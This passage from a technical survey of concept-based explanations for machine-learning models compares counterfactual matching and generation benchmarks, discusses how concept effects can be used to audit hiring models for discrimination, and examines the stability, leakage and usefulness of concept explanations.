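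Fine-tuned matching is much more accurate than ConVecs on single texts but only slightly better at ranking concepts.

### The lead of fine-tuned matching

The fine-tuned encoder is a DeBERTa network trained to predict each dataset's label, such as the disease. One of the five explained models is also a DeBERTa network trained to predict that label. Two more, T5 and Qwen 2.5, have other architectures but also learned from the dataset's labels. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o had no such training and worked from instructions alone. Averaging Toker and colleagues' errors over the three datasets gives this comparison:

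| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | Best other method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuned matching has the largest lead when the encoder and the explained model share an architecture and a task. The lead is about half as large when they share only the training labels, and it almost disappears when they share neither. On the CV data, generated counterfactuals had a lower error for GPT-4o than fine-tuned matching did (0.43 against 0.50). Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from the encoder's resemblance to the explained model. A developer explaining a fine-tuned classifier can easily train a similar encoder, but someone explaining a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to get an average error as low as 0.34.

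Resemblance does not fully explain the result. Toker and colleagues attribute it to task-specific representations, which they say produce more meaningful neighbours, and describe their findings as similar to those of Gat and colleagues. But a similarly trained encoder was no better than random on CEBaB. If it failed there because it matched texts with similar ratings, the same should have happened on LIBERTy, where it would have matched patients with the same predicted disease. This cannot have happened with DeBERTa, because estimates in accidental directions have a cosine error of about 1, which alone would bring the mean of the three measures to at least 0.33. The published results don't resolve this contradiction, so it would be risky to assume that fine-tuned matching will work on a new dataset.

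### Why generated counterfactuals did worse

On CEBaB, Approx had an error of 0.58 with one match and 0.49 with ten. On LIBERTy, it had an error of 0.45 with up to three matches. The errors of generated counterfactuals rose from about 0.3 on CEBaB to 0.55 on LIBERTy. Matching therefore did better than generation on LIBERTy mostly because generation got worse, and only slightly because matching improved.

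Toker and colleagues argue that LLMs edit text much as people do. This helps on CEBaB, where the references are human edits, but LIBERTy's references come from equations the LLM was never given. Matching avoids this problem because its candidates come from the same process as the references.

According to this account, the LLM has no information about how one concept influences another, so in the headache example it would have to guess that the headache becomes mild. The account also includes a separate claim that an edited text differs in wording from one that GPT-4o writes from scratch.

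Results on the disease dataset are evidence against the first claim as the main explanation. Only two of its seven symptoms, light sensitivity and congestion, influence another symptom. For the other five, the correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, which is the kind of edit an LLM does well. Yet generated counterfactuals had their highest error on this dataset, 0.67, compared with 0.52 on the CVs and 0.47 on the nurse interviews, both datasets where concepts influence one another much more.

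Wording is a more likely cause. In one published example, GPT-4o's counterfactual removes a patient's slight weakness, as intended, but also adds a sentence about how the patient, a psychiatric technician, enjoys helping people to cope. If such additions affect the explained model's output, they become part of the reference effect, and an editor who removes only the weakness cannot reproduce that part of the effect.

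This is not an error by Toker and colleagues' definition, because GPT-4o's wording is part of the process that generates the text. But the individual concept effect is an average over all the texts the person might have written, and LIBERTy uses only one. Toker and colleagues mention averaging over several counterfactuals as an alternative, which would show how much of the reference effect comes from the concept and how much from incidental changes in the text.

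Order-faithfulness scores also suggest that the edits were often too small to match the references. Generated counterfactuals scored only 0.10 when explaining Llama 3.1 on the disease data, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Ties can produce a score this low. If two edits both leave Llama's output unchanged, the difference between their estimated effects is zero. Zero has no sign, so it disagrees with the reference whenever the true effects differ.

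A third benchmark helps to separate the effect of who wrote the references from the effect of how they were written. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 change the writer's apparent age, gender or job in tweets on subjects such as abortion and climate change. The edited tweets served as references for explanations of models that predict the writer's stance. ChatGPT's counterfactuals had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for Gat and colleagues' matching encoder. Generation did better than matching, as on CEBaB, even though an LLM wrote the references, as on LIBERTy. Both CEBaB and the tweet benchmark used edits of existing texts as references. Matching was also at a disadvantage because its candidates were always tweets about a different subject.

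Toker and colleagues go too far in concluding that human-written references measure how well a method imitates human editing and do not measure causal effects. The workers changed a specified concept, other workers confirmed the change, and the explained model's response to the new text is a real effect of that edit. Holding the other concepts fixed is also correct, because no concept influences another in CEBaB's causal graph. It remains uncertain whether the same diner would have chosen those words.

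CEBaB's references are better suited to testing a classifier by editing its inputs, while LIBERTy's are better suited to measuring total effects, such as how an applicant's CV and grade would have differed after a different education. LIBERTy's answers, however, depend on equations that its designers chose.

### Access, labels and the target value

More access to the explained model did not lead to better explanations on either benchmark. On CEBaB, methods that use weights or retraining mostly did worse than those using only outputs. On LIBERTy's disease data, LEACE had an average error of 0.65 for the three models it could explain, compared with 0.46 for Approx on the same models.

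Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP and Approx may have done well because they are closely connected to the original model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. But TCAV and ConceptSHAP also work directly with the original model, and they were the worst at finding the direction of an effect.

Labels for the other concepts helped a little. The fairest comparison is between Approx, which uses these labels, and matching with a general encoder, which does not. On CEBaB, the error was 0.58 for Approx and 0.59 for matching. On LIBERTy, it was 0.45 for Approx and 0.49 for matching with a general sentence encoder, though the sentence encoder was slightly better on the disease data.

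The target value seems to matter much more. Gat and colleagues' random match uses only the target value, and for BERT the mean of its three errors was 0.69. In Abraham and colleagues' results, the means are 0.71 for INLP, 0.77 for CausaLM, 0.87 for TCAV and 0.97 for ConceptSHAP. Approx had nearly the same scores in both studies, so comparing their results is reasonable. Picking any review with the target value, such as bad food, was thus at least as good as four methods that examine or retrain the network but do not take into account which change the user has in mind.

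Methods such as TCAV and LEACE had a harder task because they were not given the target value, so their scores are weak evidence that internal representations are useless for explanation. The hidden-state Causal Proxy Model also alters a representation, but it receives the target value and is trained on human edits. Its errors for BERT were 0.45, 0.36 and 0.27, close to the best in the table. A fair test of TCAV or LEACE would also give them the target value.

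LIBERTy's ranking also leaves out some strong competitors. Toker and colleagues did not test Causal Proxy Models or Gat and colleagues' matching encoder, both of which did better than Approx on CEBaB.

The LLMs in these comparisons are also old by late-2026 standards. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote LIBERTy's generated counterfactuals, and the most capable model explained was GPT-4o. A newer LLM would probably make fewer editing mistakes and might better predict how one concept affects another. It would still do poorly on LIBERTy if the main difficulty is reproducing the incidental wording of a text that GPT-4o wrote from scratch.

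## Using concept explanations to detect unfair treatment

Even if an explainer estimated the effect of gender on a hiring model without error, we could not judge whether the model treats women fairly without knowing whose scores the estimate covers and what else changes along with gender.

### One applicant, all applicants and the gap between groups

The individual and average concept effects of gender describe how scores change when applicants' gender changes. A gap between groups is the difference between the average scores of the actual men and women. Statistical parity, one of the fairness criteria that Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, concerns only the gap because it requires a system to accept the same share of each group.

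These quantities can give conflicting results. For example, a hospital's model might give every application 0.5 points, plus 0.1 if a man applies to be a surgeon or a woman applies to be a nurse. The two jobs attract equally many applicants, of whom 80% are men for surgery and 80% are women for nursing. Men and women both score 0.58 on average, so there is no gap. The average effect of gender is also zero, because being a man adds 0.1 in surgery and subtracts 0.1 in nursing, even though gender changes every applicant's score by 0.1.

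A gap in scores between groups can also exist when group membership has no effect on the scores. If an occupation has only recently begun to hire women, the women who apply may be younger and have less experience. A model that counts only experience will then give them lower scores, though changing an applicant's gender at a given age would not change the score. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calls this part of a gap spurious. In its example, race can affect the score for risk of reoffending directly or through a person's prior record, while a confounder such as birthplace contributes the spurious part.

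Making a model less sensitive to mentions of race can widen the gap in its error rates between comments about different racial groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of BERT that detect hate speech in online comments. One version was also trained on copies of the comments with the group words swapped. Changing the race mentioned in a comment moved this version's predicted probability by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary version. But the gap between the shares of hateful comments missed about black people and about white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 percentage points.

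Even an individual effect of zero does not prove fair treatment. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, so the effect of her gender on the decision is zero. But the bank rejected her because of her gender, since it never checked her credit.

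Urbaniak and colleagues handle this case by changing Alice's gender while keeping the fact that she did not fail a credit check. She then gets the loan. This calculation requires a causal model of the bank's procedure, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Testing more applicants is simpler, because changing the gender of a woman with good credit would reveal the policy. An auditor should therefore look at individual effects across applicants with different qualifications, not only at the average effect.

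### Direct and total effects as measures of discrimination

In the hiring model invented earlier, gender has no direct effect on the male applicant's score but has a total effect of −0.10, through education and experience. The model therefore passes a test of direct effects but does not satisfy counterfactual fairness, which Popoola and Sheppard define as the prediction staying the same when the protected attribute changes in a causally consistent way.

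The CV dataset of Toker and colleagues has the same structure. A model that learned these data perfectly would show no direct effect of gender but would still grade the same person differently as a man and as a woman. In the nurse interviews, by contrast, gender also directly influences the risk of violence.

The argument for using the direct effect is that it concerns the employer's own decision. The employer did not cause the difference in careers, and experience may matter for the job. The test is also simple, since nobody has to work out how a person's life would have gone differently. However, it misses unfair treatment that operates through the factors it holds fixed. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) points out that gaps in employment history can encode gender, for example through parental leave. A test that changes only the name on a CV won't detect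 that a model penalises such gaps.

The total effect includes these hidden routes, as well as disadvantages that arose before the application, which a hiring model can perpetuate even if it did not create them. Critics can reply that counting those earlier disadvantages holds the employer responsible for unequal schooling. Opposing effects can also cancel out in the total, and the estimate depends on the causal model. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) applies two causal models to the same decisions. The gender gap is close to zero under the model without a direct arrow from gender to the decision, but the other model gives a less favourable result. The paper acknowledges that preferring a model without that arrow is a normative judgement.

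A third option is to divide the total effect by route. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, base their division on US employment law, under which an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it arises from job-related criteria. They separate effects through qualifications, which they call the business necessity path, from effects through proxies such as name and address, which they call redlining:

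total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

If qualifications and proxies influence each other, the split depends on which of them changes first, so they average over both orders.

Suppose the invented model also deducted 0.04 for a gap in employment, and the applicant would have had such a gap as a woman:

| Part of the effect | Change in score |
|---|---|
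| Direct | 0 |
| Through education and experience | −0.10 |
| Through the employment gap | −0.04 |
| Total | −0.14 |

On this view, the employer can defend the −0.10 but would struggle to defend the −0.04. The result depends on how the factors are sorted, and Yu and colleagues describe their sorting as one plausible choice. A degree that the job does not require arguably belongs with the proxies, while an employer might argue that an employment gap is evidence about experience. This measure matches the legal question best of the three, but it requires the most assumptions.

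### How strongly GPT-4o responds to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also used their datasets to measure how sensitive five models are to each concept. For each pair of texts, they summed the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then averaged these sums over all pairs. The score runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that moves between classes. The true effect is the corresponding change in the outcome according to the equations that generated the data. The score and the true effect both measure total effects.

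| Dataset | Concept | GPT-4o | True effect | GPT-4o as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Race | 0.417 | 0.636 | 66% |
| | Gender | 0.208 | 0.369 | 56% |
| | Age | 0.355 | 0.913 | 39% |
| | Education | 0.679 | 1.357 | 50% |
| | Work experience | 0.727 | 0.866 | 84% |
| | Certificates | 0.227 | 0.599 | 38% |
| Workplace violence | Race | 0.724 | 0.484 | 150% |
| | Gender | 0.594 | 1.271 | 47% |
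| | Age | 0.300 | 1.154 | 26% |
| | Department | 1.203 | 1.232 | 98% |

The researchers conclude that proprietary LLMs are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers train them to be. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study. Its CV results fit this conclusion, especially since it was prompted to use demographic information as well as professional details.

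However, GPT-4o also responded weakly to certificates and education, which nobody would train it to ignore. In the CV data, gender acts only through education. A model that ignored gender itself and gave education half its true weight would therefore respond to gender at about half strength, which is close to what happened. The low score for gender is thus only weak evidence that GPT-4o was trained to ignore it.

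Race in the violence data contradicts the general conclusion, because GPT-4o's sensitivity to it was one and a half times the true effect. This may not be a reaction to race itself. Toker and colleagues number the four racial groups from 0 to 3. Before rounding, each step up lowers the risk of violence by 0.2 directly and raises it by 0.2 through the nurse's department, so the two effects cancel. If a model's predictions followed the department closely but did not depend on race directly, they would reflect only the increase, and the model would seem too sensitive to race. GPT-4o's predictions did follow the department closely. Testing whether it also reacted to race would require changing race while keeping the department fixed.

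Llama 3.1 had low scores for a different reason. In the violence data, its sensitivity was between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, so it hardly mattered which concept changed. A model that gave every applicant the same grade would have zero sensitivity to every concept, including gender.

There are other reasons not to treat low sensitivity as proof of fairness. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which group benefits. The true effect isn't a standard of fairness either, because a model that matched it in the CV data would reproduce the unequal education built into that data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the models that employers use in late 2026.

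### What an auditor can test from outside

An auditor's options depend on access to the model and on whether anyone has recorded the applicants' gender or race:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Stored decisions and recorded attributes | The gap between groups |
| Stored decisions without attributes | A gap between predicted groups |
| Permission to submit new CVs | Direct effects, from pairs of edited CVs |
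| The same, plus a causal model | Total effects and effects through particular routes |
| Weights, gradients and correct answers | Candidates for proxies that nobody has thought of |

Privacy rules or company policy may prevent an employer from recording protected attributes. This makes it much harder to measure gaps between groups, but only slightly harder to measure direct effects, because an auditor who can submit CVs can write a male and a female version of each one without knowing the real applicant's gender.

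If the auditor had only the stored decisions, they would have to guess the attribute, perhaps from first names. If the groups are equally large and 10% of the guesses are wrong at random, a gap of 0.10 will be measured as 0.08. Errors that are more common for some kinds of applicant could make the measured gap too large or too small.

Yu and colleagues note that collections of real résumés usually lack demographic information, so they generated 60,800 synthetic résumés for five occupations from US population statistics. The relationships between gender, race, age, education and experience approximate those in the population. They tested four LLMs and four vision-language models on these résumés and found five patterns of discrimination that aggregate measures missed. The method needs only the models' scores. But the résumés represent employed people aged 18 to 44, who may differ from the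 people who apply to a particular firm.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. One reason is that observed data cannot identify the relevant effects without causal assumptions. Another is that researchers have built discriminatory models that fool SHAP and LIME, two common explanation methods. The first reason is weaker for direct effects when the auditor can edit inputs, but it still applies to total effects.

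Measuring effects directly also seems to work better than using explanations when choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased hate speech detectors by how much importance 16 explanation methods gave to words for social groups. No explanation method consistently worked as well as swapping the group words in a small validation set and measuring the change in output. For the LLMs, this measurement ranked the models perfectly.

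An audit of the model may still miss discrimination elsewhere in the hiring process. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* analyses a case in which safeguards blocked the known ways gender could affect the automated matching. The safeguards had no influence on the recruiter and the client, who could still discriminate.

### Proxies in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model might be easier to audit because one can read its list of concepts and delete any that stand in for gender. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored how well each photograph matched them.

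To find proxies, they trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. For men these included "a necktie", "a surgeon" and "a football", and for women "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a receptionist desk". Clothing is an obvious proxy. A football is harder to judge, since it may be needed to recognise the activity. The lists also included "clay" and "a mat", which would be hard to suspect from their names alone.

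Deleting the suspicious concepts and retraining did not make the model fairer. Tong and colleagues think the new model picked up gender from the scores of the remaining concepts, a form of leakage. Setting the suspicious concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, reduced bias amplification slightly, by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Bias amplification compares how well one can guess a person's gender from the predicted activity and from the true activity, after adding random errors to the true labels to match the model's performance. The table shows the effect of two other remedies. The first keeps only the highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. The second, adversarial debiasing, trains the model so that a second network cannot predict gender from the model's output.

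| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Ordinary classifier with adversarial debiasing | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Bottleneck with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck with only the highest scores | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same with adversarial debiasing | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best bottleneck amplified bias 28% less than the ordinary classifier. Adversarial debiasing alone, without a bottleneck, achieved more than half of that improvement. However, debiasing requires gender labels for the training images, while keeping only the highest scores does not.

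The measure describes an association between predictions and gender, so it belongs with gaps and not with concept effects.

### Searching for a bias that nobody has named

All these tests start from a known attribute. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for unwanted concepts in an image classifier without labels for any attribute. They use the classifier's mistakes:

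1. For each class, non-negative matrix factorisation extracts a small dictionary of concepts from the internal representations of image patches.
2. The method collects images that the classifier wrongly left out of the class and images that it wrongly put in.
3. For each of these images, it moves the representation a step along the gradient, in the direction that corrects the mistake.
4. A concept gets a high bias score if this step tends to add it to the wrongly excluded images and remove it from the wrongly included ones.

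An image of a waterbird contains the bird, so if the classifier misses it, the image is more likely to lack the usual water background. In a dataset where 95% of the training birds appeared on the matching background, the method did find background concepts. Suppressing them raised accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

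The second test is closer to an audit for discrimination. The classifier recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the misleading cue. Suppressing concepts raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 43.4% to 53.8%. But the suppressed concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. The method found part of how gender affected the classifier but did not identify gender itself, so a person still has to recognise long hair as a proxy for gender.

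In hiring, the method's need for correct answers would be a bigger problem than its need for gradients. The "correct" answer for an applicant may be a past manager's decision, not a matter of fact like whether a bird is a waterbird. If past managers rejected qualified women, a model that does the same makes no mistakes by this standard, so the method would have none to explain.

*ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are unusually common in one class of a dataset, without using the classifier. This can warn developers of such correlations before training. It cannot show that a particular model relies on the concept, because a network may learn to ignore a correlation, as the one with coloured bars did.

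### Whether explanations are equally good for everyone

Explanations of a fair model can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and both get the loan. The explanation emphasizes debt for one applicant and income for the other. If both explanations are accurate, the model relies on different factors for the two groups. If they are not, the difference may come from the explainer, and the model may be treating both applicants alike.

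Evidence that explainers can cause such differences comes mainly from methods that score words. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six of these methods on five language models, partly with sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Every method could produce significant gender differences in faithfulness, in stability under small changes to the input, and in complexity. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the explanation methods. But in most of their tasks, gender was the answer or strongly affected it, which should not be the case in hiring.

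Concept-based methods could have similar problems. For example, if a pool of stored CVs contains few from women, matching will find worse counterfactuals for men than for women, because each man's CV has to be matched with a woman's.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found two reasons why explanations written by LLMs can differ between groups. Particular feature values triggered errors that made explanations less faithful, and those values were more common in some groups. Differences in tone and in the features mentioned came mainly from telling the LLM the protected attribute. Withholding the attribute should therefore reduce differences in tone but not in faithfulness. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that explanation quality varied with demographic group, though it measured faithfulness only through a proxy based on outputs.

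There is less evidence on whether explanations help people notice bias. Wang and colleagues report that word scores can help people audit for fairness. The scores do contain useful information. When the researchers flagged the half of an LLM's predictions in which words about race had the highest scores, swapping those words changed the output by 5.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking an LLM to judge whether its own predictions were biased was less reliable. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less sensitive to race than the rest.

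These scores depend on a list of words to watch, just as the concept scores in Yeh and colleagues' experiment depended on knowing the right concepts. An auditor who sees a score of zero for "gender" may not notice that the model penalises employment gaps.

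## When a concept explanation can be relied on

An employer who reads that gender has no effect on a hiring model may assume that this is true of the model and that a second run would give the same answer. The employer may also assume that "gender" in the explanation means gender, and that the explanation helps in predicting the next grade. These assumptions concern four different properties:

- faithfulness: the explanation describes what drives the explained model's output
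- stability: the explanation stays the same when its maker uses other example data or another random seed
- correct meaning: the quantity that the explanation calls "food" tracks food and nothing else
- usefulness: the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do

An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. The invented classifier that ignores food gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 when the decor is good and 0.4 when the decor is bad. As before, 80% of reviews that describe good food also describe good decor, compared with 30% of reviews that describe bad food.

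| Explanation | Faithful | Stable | Correct meaning | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONEXP with many accurately labelled reviews: "good food adds 0.20" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One imperfect rewrite per run: "good decor adds 0.1", then "0.7" | On average | No | Yes | Yes |
| A direction that tracks decor but has the name "food": "good food adds 0.4" | Only for decor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct effects of 300 separate phrases about decor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

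The CONEXP explanation is useful because good food and good decor tend to occur together. If the two groups of reviews are equally large, a reader who expects "positive" whenever the food is good will be right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a reader who always expects "positive". The explanation would therefore pass a test of usefulness alone, even though it attributes the predictions to the wrong concept.

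### Different example images

The choice of example images can change an explanation completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same classifier of 365 kinds of scene twice, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A simple linear explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other.

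The nearly perpendicular TCAV directions that Poeta and colleagues describe also come from this study. Each direction detected its concept well within its own collection. It ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal, so checking detection accuracy would not have revealed that the directions differed. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that they differed because the collections contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using examples that resemble the explained model's training data.

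They tested each method on only one model, and later evidence is less discouraging. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) reports that explanations hardly changed with a different set of negative examples and, in later layers, were also somewhat robust to a change of dataset. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), methods that discover concepts without labels have a similar weakness, because a neuron can seem to respond to different things depending on the dataset used to find its strongest activations.

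### Different random seeds

TCAV finds a concept's direction by comparing examples of the concept with random examples, so each new random sample gives a slightly different direction. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often does not fall in the same way, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities.

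Suppose stripes have a clearly positive sensitivity in 60% of zebra pictures, a clearly negative one in 20%, and a true sensitivity of zero in the rest. Tiny errors in the direction determine the sign for that last group. If those pictures all change sign together, the score will be 0.8 in some runs and 0.6 in others, however many random examples each run uses. Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size to get a stable score, and one large sample to get a stable direction.

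The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 for the language model Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with 16,384 features each, a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The models and dictionary sizes differ, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that training has improved.

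The unstable features seem to matter less. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded mostly to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details. As a group, they covered much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

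Comparing runs is a fair test of stability only if the runs start independently. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the archetypal autoencoder appeared stable because its runs shared a starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change in training that makes independently started runs agree more.

### Whether a direction means what its name says

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined directions for 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet-50. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to separate 50 images that the first had misclassified as containing horses from other images without horses. On average, probes trained this second way, without any images of their concept, detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.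 The directions from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The false alarms were selected because they score highly along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained on them would recover much of that direction even if that direction represented horses perfectly.

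Checking which part of an image a concept score comes from is more direct. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that the direction for "stripes" could depend on whether the stripes in the examples were on the left or the right. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reported that concept predictors often respond to parts of the image away from the concept. More varied training data and smaller networks only partly solved the problem.

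### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition of leakage, the extra information that concept scores can carry. A score leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A similar condition defines leakage about other concepts.

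Suppose diners are satisfied by good food at low prices, but a bottleneck model has a unit for food and none for price. It gives good food a score of 0.9 at cheap restaurants and 0.7 at expensive ones. Both scores round to "good", so the concept accuracy is perfect. Yet the final step can use the price by predicting satisfaction only for scores above 0.8. If a user sees 0.7 for an expensive restaurant, confirms that the food was good and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from correct to wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another case, where the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps the model recognise men.

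In a large bottleneck, the concepts need not mean anything at all. If the original classifier computes Wφ(x) from features φ(x), and W_C holds random "concept" weights, there will usually be a final classifier W_F with

W_F W_C = W

once there are at least as many concepts as features. The bottleneck then reproduces every prediction of the original classifier, although its concept names label random numbers.

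Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Hard bottlenecks, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, pass on only yes-or-no values. In the restaurant example, this removes the hidden price but also the accuracy that depended on it.
- *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the classification into a tree of m decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts then need to be about m times as numerous to preserve accuracy.
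- *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the final classifier with a direct comparison between the concepts of an image and those of a class name. Accuracy was on average 3.94% below that of CLIP after training on the target dataset, and 9.84% below it on new datasets. Training still rewards correct classification, so the concept scores may still leak.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists ten architectures and credits four with preventing leakage. None deals with all six weaknesses the survey covers. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no measured leakage bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

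Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage must lose accuracy. Its concept scores also could not fully explain the answer, because the list omits part of what determines it. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and users can still correct its concepts. This is supposed to hold when the model retains the task information that the listed concepts lack and keeps information about each listed concept in that concept's own representation. Training encourages this by also penalising errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value.

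Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that corrections can still do harm. If R_S is the average loss after a user corrects the concepts in a set S, the harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. They construct cases in which one of the conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly, yet the harm is as large as one likes. These cases combine a rare mistake with a huge penalty, so they do not show how common harm is. The experiments are more relevant to practice. They link harm to incomplete concept lists and show that training for fully corrected concepts does not reliably protect users who correct only a few.

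Correcting only some concepts can do harm even without leakage. If a model overrates the food and underrates the service, the two errors may cancel out, and correcting only the food makes the prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. Combined with the earlier objective, the penalty substantially reduced the frequency and size of the harm while preserving accuracy. If a model's concept list is incomplete, this is a better remedy than removing all leakage, but the model's concept scores still don't show its full reasoning.

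### Faithfulness can differ between concepts

A single reliability score for a whole explainer can hide large differences between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four collections. One pathway used MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other asked a vision-language model about the same three concepts.

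ConceptSMILE blacks out parts of each photograph in 50 combinations and records how the concept scores change. It then fits a simple model to these changes to find the regions that matter for each concept. It measures faithfulness as the correlation between hiding relevant regions and the change in the concept's score. The table averages the published results over the four collections and shows how accurately the important regions matched the real structures.

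| Concept | Faithfulness, MedSAM | Faithfulness, vision-language model | Location accuracy, MedSAM | Location accuracy, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Blood vessels | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Optic disc | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

For blood vessels, the vision-language model was more faithful, but MedSAM located them better. Stability followed a third pattern. When Mollapour and colleagues added a date to the photographs, MedSAM's explanations of the optic disc overlapped almost completely with those for the original photographs (0.96 to 0.98), although their faithfulness was moderate.

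With ten photographs per collection, only 7 of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The test also measures only how the concept scores respond to the image, so it would not show whether a diagnosis depends on those scores.

### Whether explanations help people predict the model

Yeh and colleagues' experiment with cabs and captions involved two concepts, and almost everyone used them correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested longer explanations on 125 people recruited online. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and a formula used their marks to predict which of four scenes the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

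| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example images | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

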